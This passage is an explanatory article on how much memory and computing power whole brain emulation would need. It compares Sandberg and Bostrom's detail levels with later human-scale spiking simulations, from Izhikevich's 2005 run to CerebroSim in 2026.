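John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, proposed this scheme of levels. A level 1 model consists of perhaps 100 to 1,000 modules, each doing a job such as recognising faces, and the programmer has to know how every module works. Level 2 records how 100,000 brain regions connect, which takes only 30 megabytes. Level 3 represents groups of neurons by their average activity, much as ordinary artificial neural networks do.

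Level 4 is the spiking neural network, which usually represents each cell as a point neuron, a few variables with no internal geometry. Level 5 divides each neuron into compartments, short pieces of its branches that each have their own voltage and pass current to their neighbours. It also tracks the ion channels, the pores in the membrane that open and close to produce a spike. Levels 6 to 9 add, in order, the concentrations of small molecules, the concentrations of proteins, the states of those proteins, and their locations inside the cell. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 would include quantum effects.

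Models further down this list require more computing power but less understanding of the brain. For example, a modeller can calculate the currents in a patch of cortex without knowing what the patch does. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought that the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9, but that level 4 or 5 could be enough for later ones once researchers understood the basics.

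### Storage, speed and projected dates

The table gives the estimates for a human brain. Each memory date is the first year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough RAM. They calculated each speed date twice, once from the growth of supercomputers and once from the prices of ordinary computers.

| Level | Storage | Year, memory | Operations per second | Year, speed (supercomputers) | Year, speed (ordinary computers) |
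|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 0.05 PB | 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | 8 PB | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Compartments and ion channels | 10 PB | 2019 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Small molecules | 1,000 PB | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteins | 10,000 PB | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8. States of proteins | 100,000 PB | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
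| 9. Locations of proteins | 1 million PB | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹¹ PB | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom based their dates on price records from earlier decades. RAM per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, somewhat more slowly than the RAM in Buttazzo's personal computers. Speed per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion instead of $1 million could start three tenfold increases earlier, which is 14.4 years for memory. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out the simulated body and surroundings that an emulation would need. They estimated that a convincing environment would need several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what level 4 requires.

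Two entries in the speed columns look wrong. The level 4 inputs are 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The larger figure would delay the date by about four to six years. The supercomputer column starts from Roadrunner, an American machine that reached 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. The column heading lists that speed at $1 million, but Sandberg and Bostrom themselves put Roadrunner's price at about $100 million. Correcting the price makes every date in the column 7.4 years later, and level 4 becomes affordable in 2026.

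Actual prices for computing speed have been between the two forecasts. In January 2025, $1 million bought about a thousand RTX 5080 graphics cards, which together perform 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. For that date, the formula for ordinary computers gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and the formula for supercomputers, using Roadrunner's actual price, gives 4 × 10¹⁷.

Memory prices fell far more slowly than forecast. On the 2008 trend, $1 million would have bought more than 200 PB in October 2025. At that month's contract prices, it bought about 250 TB, roughly a thousandth as much. The 8 PB needed for level 4 would have cost $32 million in chips alone, and by September 2026 the shortage had raised that to about $179 million.

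Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a bigger problem than memory. For a spiking network (level 4), memory is now the bigger problem, since enough graphics cards for 10¹⁸ operations per second would cost about $18 million at their 2025 launch price. Speed is still the bigger problem at level 5, where the memory costs only a quarter more than at level 4 but 10²² operations per second would take some 180 million graphics cards.

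Sandberg and Bostrom were right that a large computer would be able to hold a model of the brain. The Aurora supercomputer, with about 20 PB, has room for level 4 or level 5 by their estimates. Level 6 would need about 50 times that capacity.

### Where the additional bytes come from

The storage for each level is the number of elements in the model multiplied by the bytes each one needs. Levels 5 to 9 use one byte per variable.

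| Level | Calculation | Increase over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁵ synapses × 8 bytes | 160-fold |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10 variables | 1.25-fold |
| 6 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 100 small molecules | 100-fold |
| 7 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 1,000 proteins and small molecules | 10-fold |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 1,000 proteins × 10 states | 10-fold |
| 9 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 1,000 proteins × 100 states or locations | 10-fold |
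| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules × 31 bytes | 310,000-fold |

Storage increases most at the last step, from level 9 to level 10. Up to level 9, the model stores the amount of each substance in a compartment, so a million identical molecules take no more space than one. At level 10, it stores a separate record for each molecule, with 14 bytes for position, 14 for velocity, two for type and one for state.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is small partly because the 10 PB estimate for level 5 omits the addresses that record which neurons connect, even though level 5 is supposed to contain everything in level 4. Four bytes of address for each of 10¹⁵ synapses would raise the estimate to 14 PB, and a 37-bit address needs slightly more than four bytes. The estimate also uses one byte per variable, which is very coarse for a voltage that changes by tiny amounts at every step. With the usual four bytes per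 variable, the compartments alone would take 40 PB.

How much the branches add depends mostly on how finely the modeller divides them. The standard equations for a spiking membrane, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, have four variables: the voltage and three that describe how far the ion channels are open. At 4 bytes each, a compartment takes 16 bytes. For 86 billion neurons, that gives:

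- 1.4 terabytes with one compartment per neuron
- 6.9 terabytes with five
- 1.4 PB with 1,000
- 14 PB with 10,000, the number that level 5 assumes

The weights of 10¹⁴ synapses take 0.4 PB. The compartments need that much memory only when each neuron has about 290 of them. With five per neuron, they need less than 2% as much memory as the weights, so the total still depends almost entirely on the synapses.

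### A range that is too wide

Zanichelli and colleagues give the 2008 estimates as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second and 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage (0.6 PB to 1.4 × 10¹² PB). The speeds match levels 3 to 9, but both storage figures come from a different table, in which Sandberg and Bostrom collected other people's estimates and some of their own.

The upper figure is almost certainly an error. It belongs to a model with 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 compartments in each and 14 one-byte values per compartment:

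10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 14 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ bytes = 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits

This is 14 PB, an unremarkable result for level 5. The printed figure is exactly 10¹¹ times larger, so someone may have multiplied by the number of neurons, 10¹¹, twice. The lower figure, from a 1995 estimate by Eugene Leitl, also seems too high for its inputs. He assumed 10¹³ synapses, each with a 34-bit address and a few 8-bit values, which comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

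The table these figures come from also includes more extreme estimates, Landauer's 10⁹ bits and another of 10⁸⁴³² bits. The second is far more than the laws of physics allow any material object to hold. The storage required for levels 3 to 9 runs from 4 × 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10²¹ bits, or from 0.05 PB to a million PB. That range spans a factor of 20 million instead of two trillion.

### Two scenarios from 2025

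For their own estimate, Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the hardware needed to run two kinds of model. The simpler one has point neurons like those of Igarashi and colleagues, and synapses that produce a current that rises and fades smoothly after each spike. The second has five-compartment neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses with short-term plasticity. The effect of each of these synapses depends on its recent activity, because it has a stock of resources that runs down when spikes arrive in quick succession and recovers within seconds.

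Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 1 to 3 PB of memory and 10¹⁹ operations per second, without separating the two scenarios. At 10¹⁴ synapses, 1 to 3 PB is 10 to 30 bytes per synapse, enough for two to seven 32-bit variables. The five compartments add only about 7 TB, so extra variables at the synapses can account for nearly the whole range. The estimate is for variables that change during a run. If it leaves out the fixed addresses, they add almost 0.5 PB.

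Either model needs a computing cluster on the scale of those used to train large AI models. At 192 gigabytes per accelerator, 1 PB would fill the memory of about 5,200 accelerators, and 3 PB about 15,600. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the five-compartment model's requirement with Colossus, a cluster the AI company xAI built with 100,000 processors. A simulation of a worm's or fruit fly's brain would fit on a single modern graphics processor, and one of a mouse's brain would need a fairly small cluster.

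Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, gives similar figures for a general audience in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He estimates 1 to 100 kilobytes for each simple neuron and its synapses, or 0.09 to 8.6 PB for a whole brain. He expects that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 20,000 graphics processors, which would still spend most of their time moving data.

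The gap between processor speed and memory performance has been growing for decades. Every two years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak speed of processors has tripled, while the rate at which memory delivers data has grown 1.6-fold and the rate of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Between NEC's Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of the early 2000s, and El Capitan, speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity 540-fold. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that RAM was growing much faster in size than in speed, and suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory.

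Event-driven programming would reduce the load on processors. Simulations usually update every synapse at fixed steps, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, which for 10¹⁴ synapses means 10¹⁸ updates per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire four times per second, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ updates per second, or 2,500 times fewer. This does not reduce memory use, because the program must still store every synapse between spikes.

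Both scenarios omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). They also omit long-term plasticity, so a brain simulated this way could not form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that neither scenario is an upper limit, and that very detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

### One neuron as a deep network

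Another way to judge how much detail a neuron needs is to find how large an artificial network must be to replace it. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) did this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, using a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They trained networks to predict the cell's spikes, to the millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. Accurate prediction required five to eight layers, but one hidden layer was enough when they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors let nearby inputs on a branch reinforce one another, so much of the difficulty comes from how inputs interact within the branches.

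Three of the researchers' later models allow an estimate of the storage, since they come with the dimensions of the networks. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, published networks that imitate 24 different neuron models. Here the network has a fixed size of three layers with 128 filters each, and its error serves as a measure of the neuron's complexity. The worse the network predicts the spikes, the more complex the neuron. Going by the labels on the files, a filter covers 54 time steps in the first layer and 12 in the other two. With 1,000 inputs, about the average for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the number of weights is roughly

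first layer: 1,000 × 54 × 128 ≈ 6.9 million
second and third layers: 2 × 128 × 128 × 12 ≈ 0.4 million

The network's 7.3 million weights take up 29 megabytes at 4 bytes each. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had its own network, the simulation would need 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, or 2,500 PB, which is 500 times Buttazzo's figure. Additional layers of the same size would add little storage, because nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which uses about 28 kilobytes per synapse.

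Almost none of this has to be stored separately for each neuron. The weights describe how a kind of cell responds to its inputs, so neurons of the same type could share one network. Even 10,000 types would take only 0.3 terabytes. What remains is the information that differs from neuron to neuron:

- For each synapse, the address of the sending neuron (37 bits), a strength (32 bits) and a position among the network's 1,000 inputs (10 bits). For 10¹⁴ synapses this comes to 1 PB.
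- For each neuron, the recent outputs of the first two layers, which the next layer needs. At 12 steps, 128 values and 4 bytes, they take 12 kilobytes per neuron, or about 1.1 PB in all.

Sharing reduces 2,500 PB to about 2 PB, within the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for their two scenarios. It does not reduce the computation, because every neuron still has to run its network each millisecond, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ multiplications per second for the whole brain. Sharing also assumes that neurons of one type differ only in their connections. Real neurons also differ in the shape of their branches, and nobody knows how much of that variation a simulation could ignore.

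The size of these networks is also a poor guide to the minimum storage a neuron requires. Deep networks are convenient for measuring how complicated a neuron's responses are, but they store those responses inefficiently. A model with 10,000 compartments at 14 bytes each takes 140 kilobytes, about 1/200 of the network's 29 megabytes.

### Which details matter

All these totals depend on an open biological question, which Sandberg and Bostrom describe in terms of scale separation. In a system with scale separation, small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few averages, so a model can leave the details out. For instance, a model can copy a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its chips. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so an accurate prediction must include the smallest eddies. Whole brain emulation is possible only if the brain has scale separation somewhere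 above the level of atoms.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, which is some evidence that small events matter. But brains are noisy, and people remain themselves despite constant random variation in their synapses. A model whose errors are smaller than this noise would be practically indistinguishable from the original, even if the two gradually diverged. The experiment is therefore a good reason to simulate individual neurons but a much weaker reason to simulate their molecules.

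Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would require at least level 4, and that including ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell and the randomness of synapses would probably require level 6 or a more detailed level. Other participants wanted at least level 5 for individual brains. Level 6 needs 125 times as much storage as level 4, a far larger gap than the one between estimates of the number of synapses in the brain.

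Definitions from 2025 also leave room for disagreement about how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues accept point neurons in what they call a minimal brain emulation if the model covers nearly all neurons, follows an accurate wiring diagram, distinguishes cell types and works at the timescale of spikes. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets a higher standard for a biologically faithful emulation, requiring multi-compartment neurons, non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulators, connections that grow and disappear, and a virtual body. Neither of the scenarios for which the 2025 report calculated hardware would meet his standard.

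In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. Even the higher figure is a tenth of what Sandberg and Bostrom calculated for level 5. One reason for the gap is that level 5 divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five are often enough to capture how the branches and the cell body interact.

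The larger reason is that Carlsmith asked a different question, namely how much computing power a machine needs to perform the brain's tasks equally well by any method. Such a machine does not need a particular person's memories, and it can use the kind of efficient program that Moravec was counting on. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it might do a person's job without being an emulation of that person's brain. Carlsmith's figure is therefore not a guide to what preserving an individual would require, and levels 6 to 10 are unnecessary if the goal is only equivalent performance.

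His estimate is also for speed, which does not translate directly into memory. A model may need few operations per second because it has few connections, or because it has many but seldom uses them. In the event-driven example, 10¹⁴ synapses need fewer than 10¹⁵ updates per second but still take up 0.9 PB, including their addresses.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a reference model of a small piece of brain at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes noticeably. Zanichelli and colleagues want to start with worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, for which researchers can collect wiring, molecular and activity data from the same animals. Without such experiments, the first emulation may need more storage than later ones, because its builders will have to keep details they cannot show to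 be unnecessary.

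## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, 2005 to 2026

Since 2005, at least four groups have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, or more. The simulations were at roughly the level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom call a spiking network. Three of the runs, including the first, seem not to have stored individual synapses. In the runs that did, the computers had about 10 to 100 bytes of memory per synapse. Where the speed is known, the simulations ran hundreds to millions of times slower than a brain.

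### Izhikevich's run of 2005

Eugene Izhikevich, a researcher at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain on 27 October 2005. His account, copied in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, gives 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. The model represented a 300 by 300 millimetre sheet of cortex and parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Its neurons fired in patterns like those recorded in mammals, and the network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, two frequency bands found in recordings of real brains.

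Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz, so the simulation ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

The computers could not have stored the synapses. Even with 4 gigabytes of RAM per processor, a generous amount for 2005, the cluster would have had only 108 gigabytes, while 10¹⁵ weights of 4 bytes each need 4,000 terabytes. Disks would have been too slow. TCU 360's *researcher imitates real brain activity*, a student news report on a lecture by Izhikevich, mentions more than 10,000 terabytes of data, or more than 10 bytes per synapse, which is about what a weight and a target address would take. If each of the 27 machines read from its disk at 50 megabytes per second, reading 10,000 terabytes once would take 86 days, longer than the whole run.

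Izhikevich must therefore have used regenerated synapses, which a program recomputes from a random-number seed each time it needs them. This fits Acamedia's *large brain simulations*, which describes the model as a simpler version of a smaller one, with the same anatomy but no plasticity. Recomputing also seems to have been fast enough, since the 27 processors ran about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in 50 days, or 350 per synapse.

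In the lecture, Izhikevich said that a model of this size might run in real time by 2016, on just under a million processors. Scaling up his 2005 run gives a similar figure. Running it in real time would have taken 27 × 4.32 million, or 117 million, 2005 processors. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, 2016 processors would be about 160 times as fast, and about 730,000 would be enough. IBM used more than 1.5 million processor cores in 2012, but its simulation was still over 1,500 times slower than real time. Individual cores had stopped getting faster at the old rate, and large clusters spend much of their time moving data.

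A volunteer project called Artificial Intelligence System used computers lent by their owners to try to beat the 2016 date. It reported 100 billion simulated neurons in July 2008 and over 700 billion by April 2009, but its website went offline after November 2010.

### The dispute over IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009 a team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* called it the first "near real-time" simulation of a brain with a billion neurons and 10 trillion learning synapses. The team ran it on a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors.

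The team had run two large models. One had 0.9 billion neurons with random connections and was updated every millisecond. The other had 1.6 billion neurons, with connections based on measurements of a cat's visual cortex, and was updated every 0.1 milliseconds. For each spike per second in the neurons' average firing rate, the first model ran 83 times slower than real time and the second 643 times slower. If neurons fire four times per second, the slowdowns are about 330 and 2,600, so "near real-time" exaggerated the speed of even the faster model.

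Henry Markram, who was leading a competing effort to simulate brains in much more biological detail, accused the IBM team of fakery. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung observes that the two sides had no agreed test of success. He also explains that the choice of neuron model matters because simple models treat all neurons as working in essentially the same way, by adding up weighted inputs, while real neurons have different mixtures of ion channels and in principle each behaves differently. Seung hopes that neurons fall into a manageable number of types, so that a modeller can measure each type once.

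Critics objected to IBM's comparison of its model with a cat, since the model shared little with a cat's cortex apart from its size and some of its wiring. They did not dispute IBM's figures for neurons and synapses. The same objection applies to the human-scale simulations, and some of the people who ran them have been careful not to overstate the resemblance. When RIKEN (2013) announced a record simulation on the K computer, it stated that the simulated neurons were connected randomly and that the run was not meant to provide new insight into the brain.

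*Why build a virtual brain?* (Colombo, 2016) argues that such runs currently teach researchers more about the computer than about the brain. They show how a machine trades off memory, computation and communication, which is useful for building better machines. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* (Tangermann) quotes Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer simulation, as saying that large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones. It also quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who thinks researchers can make brain-sized simulations but cannot simulate the brain itself.

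### Memory and speed in the later runs

IBM's next simulations were much larger. In 2012 the company simulated 65 billion neurons on 16 racks of Blue Gene/Q, a newer supercomputer. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time, with neurons firing 8.1 times per second on average. That November, IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used all 96 racks of Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q machine at Livermore, to simulate a network of 530 billion neurons, six times as many as in a human brain.

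The table compares these runs with later ones. Except for the K computer, the memory listed is the total for all the processors involved, so the bytes per synapse are upper limits.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Bytes per synapse | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | synapses probably not stored | – | 4.3 million |
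| IBM, 16 racks, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 0.25 PB | 16 | 388 |
| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.5 PB | 11 | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 1 PB | 96 | 2,400 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | synapses not stored individually | – | – |
| NEST GPU, Leonardo, 2025 | 0.23 billion | 2.6 trillion | 0.066 PB | 25 | – |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 2.65 PB | 27 | not stated |

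IBM needed so little memory per synapse because it was simulating its own chip design, TrueNorth. The published totals work out to 256 neurons and 256 × 256 synapses for each of the chip's cores. Each core's connections therefore fit in a small, complete table, so the program does not have to store an address for every synapse. But this design gives each neuron only about 260 synapses, while a typical neuron in the cortex has several thousand.

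The K computer simulation had about 2% of the brain's neurons, with about 6,000 synapses each. RIKEN described it as 1% of the brain's network. That is correct for synapses if the brain has 10¹⁵ of them, but if it has 10¹⁴, the figure would be 10%. Harris (2013) reports that the run used a petabyte of memory, at 24 bytes per synapse, but 10.4 trillion synapses at that size take only 0.25 PB. The other 0.75 PB probably held neurons, message buffers and tables that map each sending neuron to its synapses on each processor.

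Such tables become a serious problem as networks grow. NEST, the program that Diesmann's group used, sent every spike to every processor, and each processor then had to check whether any of its own neurons received input from the sender. Diesmann explained in a 2018 announcement in R&D World that an efficient check takes one bit per processor for every neuron in the network. That is 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons and 10.75 gigabytes for 86 billion, more than 60% of the memory of a K computer node. Across the 82,944 nodes of the 2013 run, the bits for 86 billion neurons would add up to 0.89 PB, more than the weights and target addresses of 10¹⁴ synapses. NEST's developers have since changed the program to send spikes only to the processors that need them.

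In 2019, researchers simulated 68 billion neurons, 39 times as many as in 2013, on the same number of K computer nodes. This was possible because they modelled the cerebellum. *Digital Twin Brain* gives an average of 85 synapses per cerebellar neuron. If the 2019 model used the same average, it had about 5.8 trillion synapses, fewer than the 2013 network. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much storage it needs.

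The Digital Brain, by Lu and colleagues, was the first of these later runs to match the current count of 86 billion neurons in a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes how the researchers based its connections on magnetic resonance images of a person's brain and divided the work among 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Each simulated neuron has only about 560 synapses on average. Storing a weight and a target address for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, at 9 bytes per synapse, would take 0.43 PB, or 31 gigabytes on each GPU. However, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses.

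### Leonardo and the projection for JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues want to store every synapse of a network the size of the human cortex. They developed NEST GPU, a version of NEST for graphics processors, and intend to run it on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. They expect JUPITER to hold 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Tangermann reports that the team had already run a network of this size on JUPITER, but Golosio and colleagues' paper presents it only as a projection.

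The largest network the researchers measured ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose rules did not allow a larger run. It had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the synapses projected for JUPITER. For larger networks, they used four GPUs to build four pieces of the network as if the rest existed. This measures the memory and construction time each piece needs, but not simulation speed, because no spikes travel between the pieces.

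The method is sound for memory because the GPUs don't need to communicate while building the network. When a neuron on one GPU connects to neurons on another, the receiving GPU stores the synapses and an entry that stands for the sender. Both GPUs need the same list of sending neurons, and each generates it from the same random seed, so they don't have to exchange it. Here the program uses the seed once, to build the network, and then keeps the synapses in memory.

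Some of the tables can also be stored in the CPUs' slower memory, which frees space on the GPUs but slows down the simulation. With the setting that uses the least GPU memory, the researchers estimate that a network spread over 4,096 nodes would still fit, although Leonardo has only 3,456. The tables stop growing at about 3,072 nodes because each neuron has 11,250 incoming connections, and once there are more GPUs than that, adding another does not increase the number of senders each GPU has to track.

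Golosio and colleagues expect a network running on all of Leonardo to have 3.5 × 10¹³ connections, which they say is about 10% of the number in the human cortex. By that count the cortex has about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ connections, and the JUPITER network would have less than a third as many. It would also have only 5,000 synapses per neuron, less than half as many as the test network. Still, its 10¹⁴ individually stored synapses would be almost ten times the K computer's 10.4 trillion.

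Golosio and colleagues also report the speed of a more realistic model, which represents 32 areas of a macaque monkey's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs. If memory permits, a simulation on JUPITER should therefore be much faster than the one on the K computer, but how much faster depends on how well thousands of GPUs can exchange spikes.

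### CerebroSim, September 2026

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report a simulation with 86 billion neurons, the current estimate for the human brain, and 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the estimated range. The simulation ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China.

The researchers divided images of a brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue, and gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. The cortex has 18,432 voxels with about 16 billion neurons in total, and the rest of the brain has 1,536 voxels with about 70 billion. The connection strengths between voxels come from a type of scan that follows the brain's fibre bundles, and the program uses them as probabilities when it connects neurons at random. The neurons are the same simple kind of point neuron that Igarashi and colleagues use, and they also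 receive random background input.

Each LineShine node has 576 gigabytes of memory, 64 of them in fast HBM and 512 in ordinary DRAM. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes, which together have

4,608 × 576 × 10⁹ bytes ≈ 2.65 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is 2.65 PB, or 27 bytes per synapse, and roughly half of Buttazzo's five million gigabytes. The simulation may need less, since the operating system and message buffers also take up memory, and the researchers may not have tried every number of nodes. A quarter of the brain fit on 576 nodes. If that quarter had a quarter of the synapses, it needed at most 13 bytes per synapse. The larger network probably needs more memory per synapse because each processor must track more senders.

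Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computation but do not state how much brain activity the run simulated, so readers cannot calculate its slowdown from the paper. The simulated time could be anything from a fraction of a second to many minutes. At 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run performed about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, but this does not determine the simulated time either, because estimates of how many operations one simulated second requires differ by a factor of thousands.

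The program scales well to more nodes. The whole-brain model ran 3.76 times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608, which is 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. In another test, the researchers enlarged the network along with the machine, from 144 to 18,432 nodes. The main part of the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency, or 77% when the time to set up the network and finish the run is included.

The biological results are much more limited. The researchers compared simulations of a normal and an epileptic brain by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, about one in 15 million of the model's neurons. The epileptic version fired less regularly. A plausible firing pattern in four voxels is weak evidence that the other 19,964 behave like those in a real brain. The researchers present the model as a practical tool for studying brain disorders, but they acknowledge that its output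 does not yet match the signals brain scanners record.

### What regenerated synapses can and cannot store

CerebroSim's developers reduced its memory in two steps. They tested both on 144 nodes, with a network covering 0.78% of the brain's regions.

The first step shortens the index that each process (one running copy of the program, with its own share of the network) uses to find the synapses of a neuron that has just fired. A standard index has an entry for every neuron in the network, but CerebroSim keeps only the entries for neurons with targets in that process. This reduced memory to 65.0% of the original amount.

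In the second step, the program regenerates synapses instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's number with a few other values, such as the group of connections involved and a seed for the whole simulation. It feeds the result into a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value. The sequence determines the neuron's targets, weights and delays, so the neuron has the same synapses each time it fires. This reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original amount, and the developers describe the effect on running time as negligible.

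These percentages do not apply to the full brain, where the standard index would not fit in memory. With 8 bytes per entry, an index of 86 billion neurons takes 688 gigabytes. LineShine runs 16 processes on each node, and each would need its own copy, so a node would need 11 terabytes but has only 0.576 terabytes. The shorter index solves this problem because the connections are sparse. A neuron with about 1,160 synapses can have targets in at most 1,160 of the 294,912 processes, so a process needs entries for no more than 0.4% of the brain's neurons on average.

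The program can regenerate synapses instead of storing them only because they are random and never change, so they contain almost no information beyond the rules that generate them. In CerebroSim, the information specific to a particular brain comes from the scans. The matrix of connections between 19,968 voxels has about 400 million entries, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. A list of 10¹⁴ synapses with their weights and target addresses would take up about 540,000 times as much space.

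A person's memories cannot be in those 1.6 gigabytes if they depend on which individual synapses are strong and which are weak, as most neuroscientists believe. Two people with the same scan would get the same simulated brain, whatever they had learned. The model could not learn anything new either, because if experience strengthened a synapse, the program would restore the original weight the next time the neuron fired.

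A program could regenerate the targets and store only the weights, which would allow learning in a network whose wiring stays fixed. To copy a particular brain, it would have to store the targets too.

LineShine has enough memory for either. The 18,432 nodes used in the largest run have 10.6 PB of memory, or 106 bytes per synapse, more than the K computer simulation used. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because there is too little biological evidence on how to set it across a whole brain, not because they lacked memory. For networks with about 10¹⁴ synapses, regeneration is therefore a way to use fewer nodes. Izhikevich, who had 27 processors in 2005, had to use it.

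### Moving spikes between processors

A simulation's speed depends mostly on how quickly data reaches the processors, not on memory capacity. Updating a point neuron takes very little arithmetic, but each spike has to reach thousands of synapses scattered across the machine.

In CerebroSim, a process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and the average message is only 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. With 357-byte messages, they would use about 4% of their capacity.

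Feng and colleagues solve this by combining messages that travel in the same direction and passing them on in several hops. They also use the delays in the brain's own connections. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the program can send urgent spikes first and move the others while the processors are calculating. In their tests, these methods made the program 59% to 262% faster than standard ways of sending messages to many processors.

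Inside a process, many threads deliver spikes at once, and two of them may try to change the same neuron. The usual solution is to make one wait for the other. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to a single thread. Each thread reads all the arriving spikes and handles only those meant for its own neurons, which adds some reading but avoids the waiting.

Even so, CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ that the LineShine nodes in the full run could theoretically do. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2009 that simulating a human cortex in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. LineShine is that powerful, but a program that uses only 1% of its capability would need a machine a hundred times larger.

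Keeping data closer to the processors speeds up simulations. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, used chips in which every core has its own small, very fast memory. On four of these chips, a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this model. On eight chips it ran only 15.6 times faster than real time, because the extra communication took more time than the extra computing power saved. The network filled most of the memory on four chips, although it has only about a millionth of the brain's neurons.

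### Végh's argument that processors cannot simulate a whole brain

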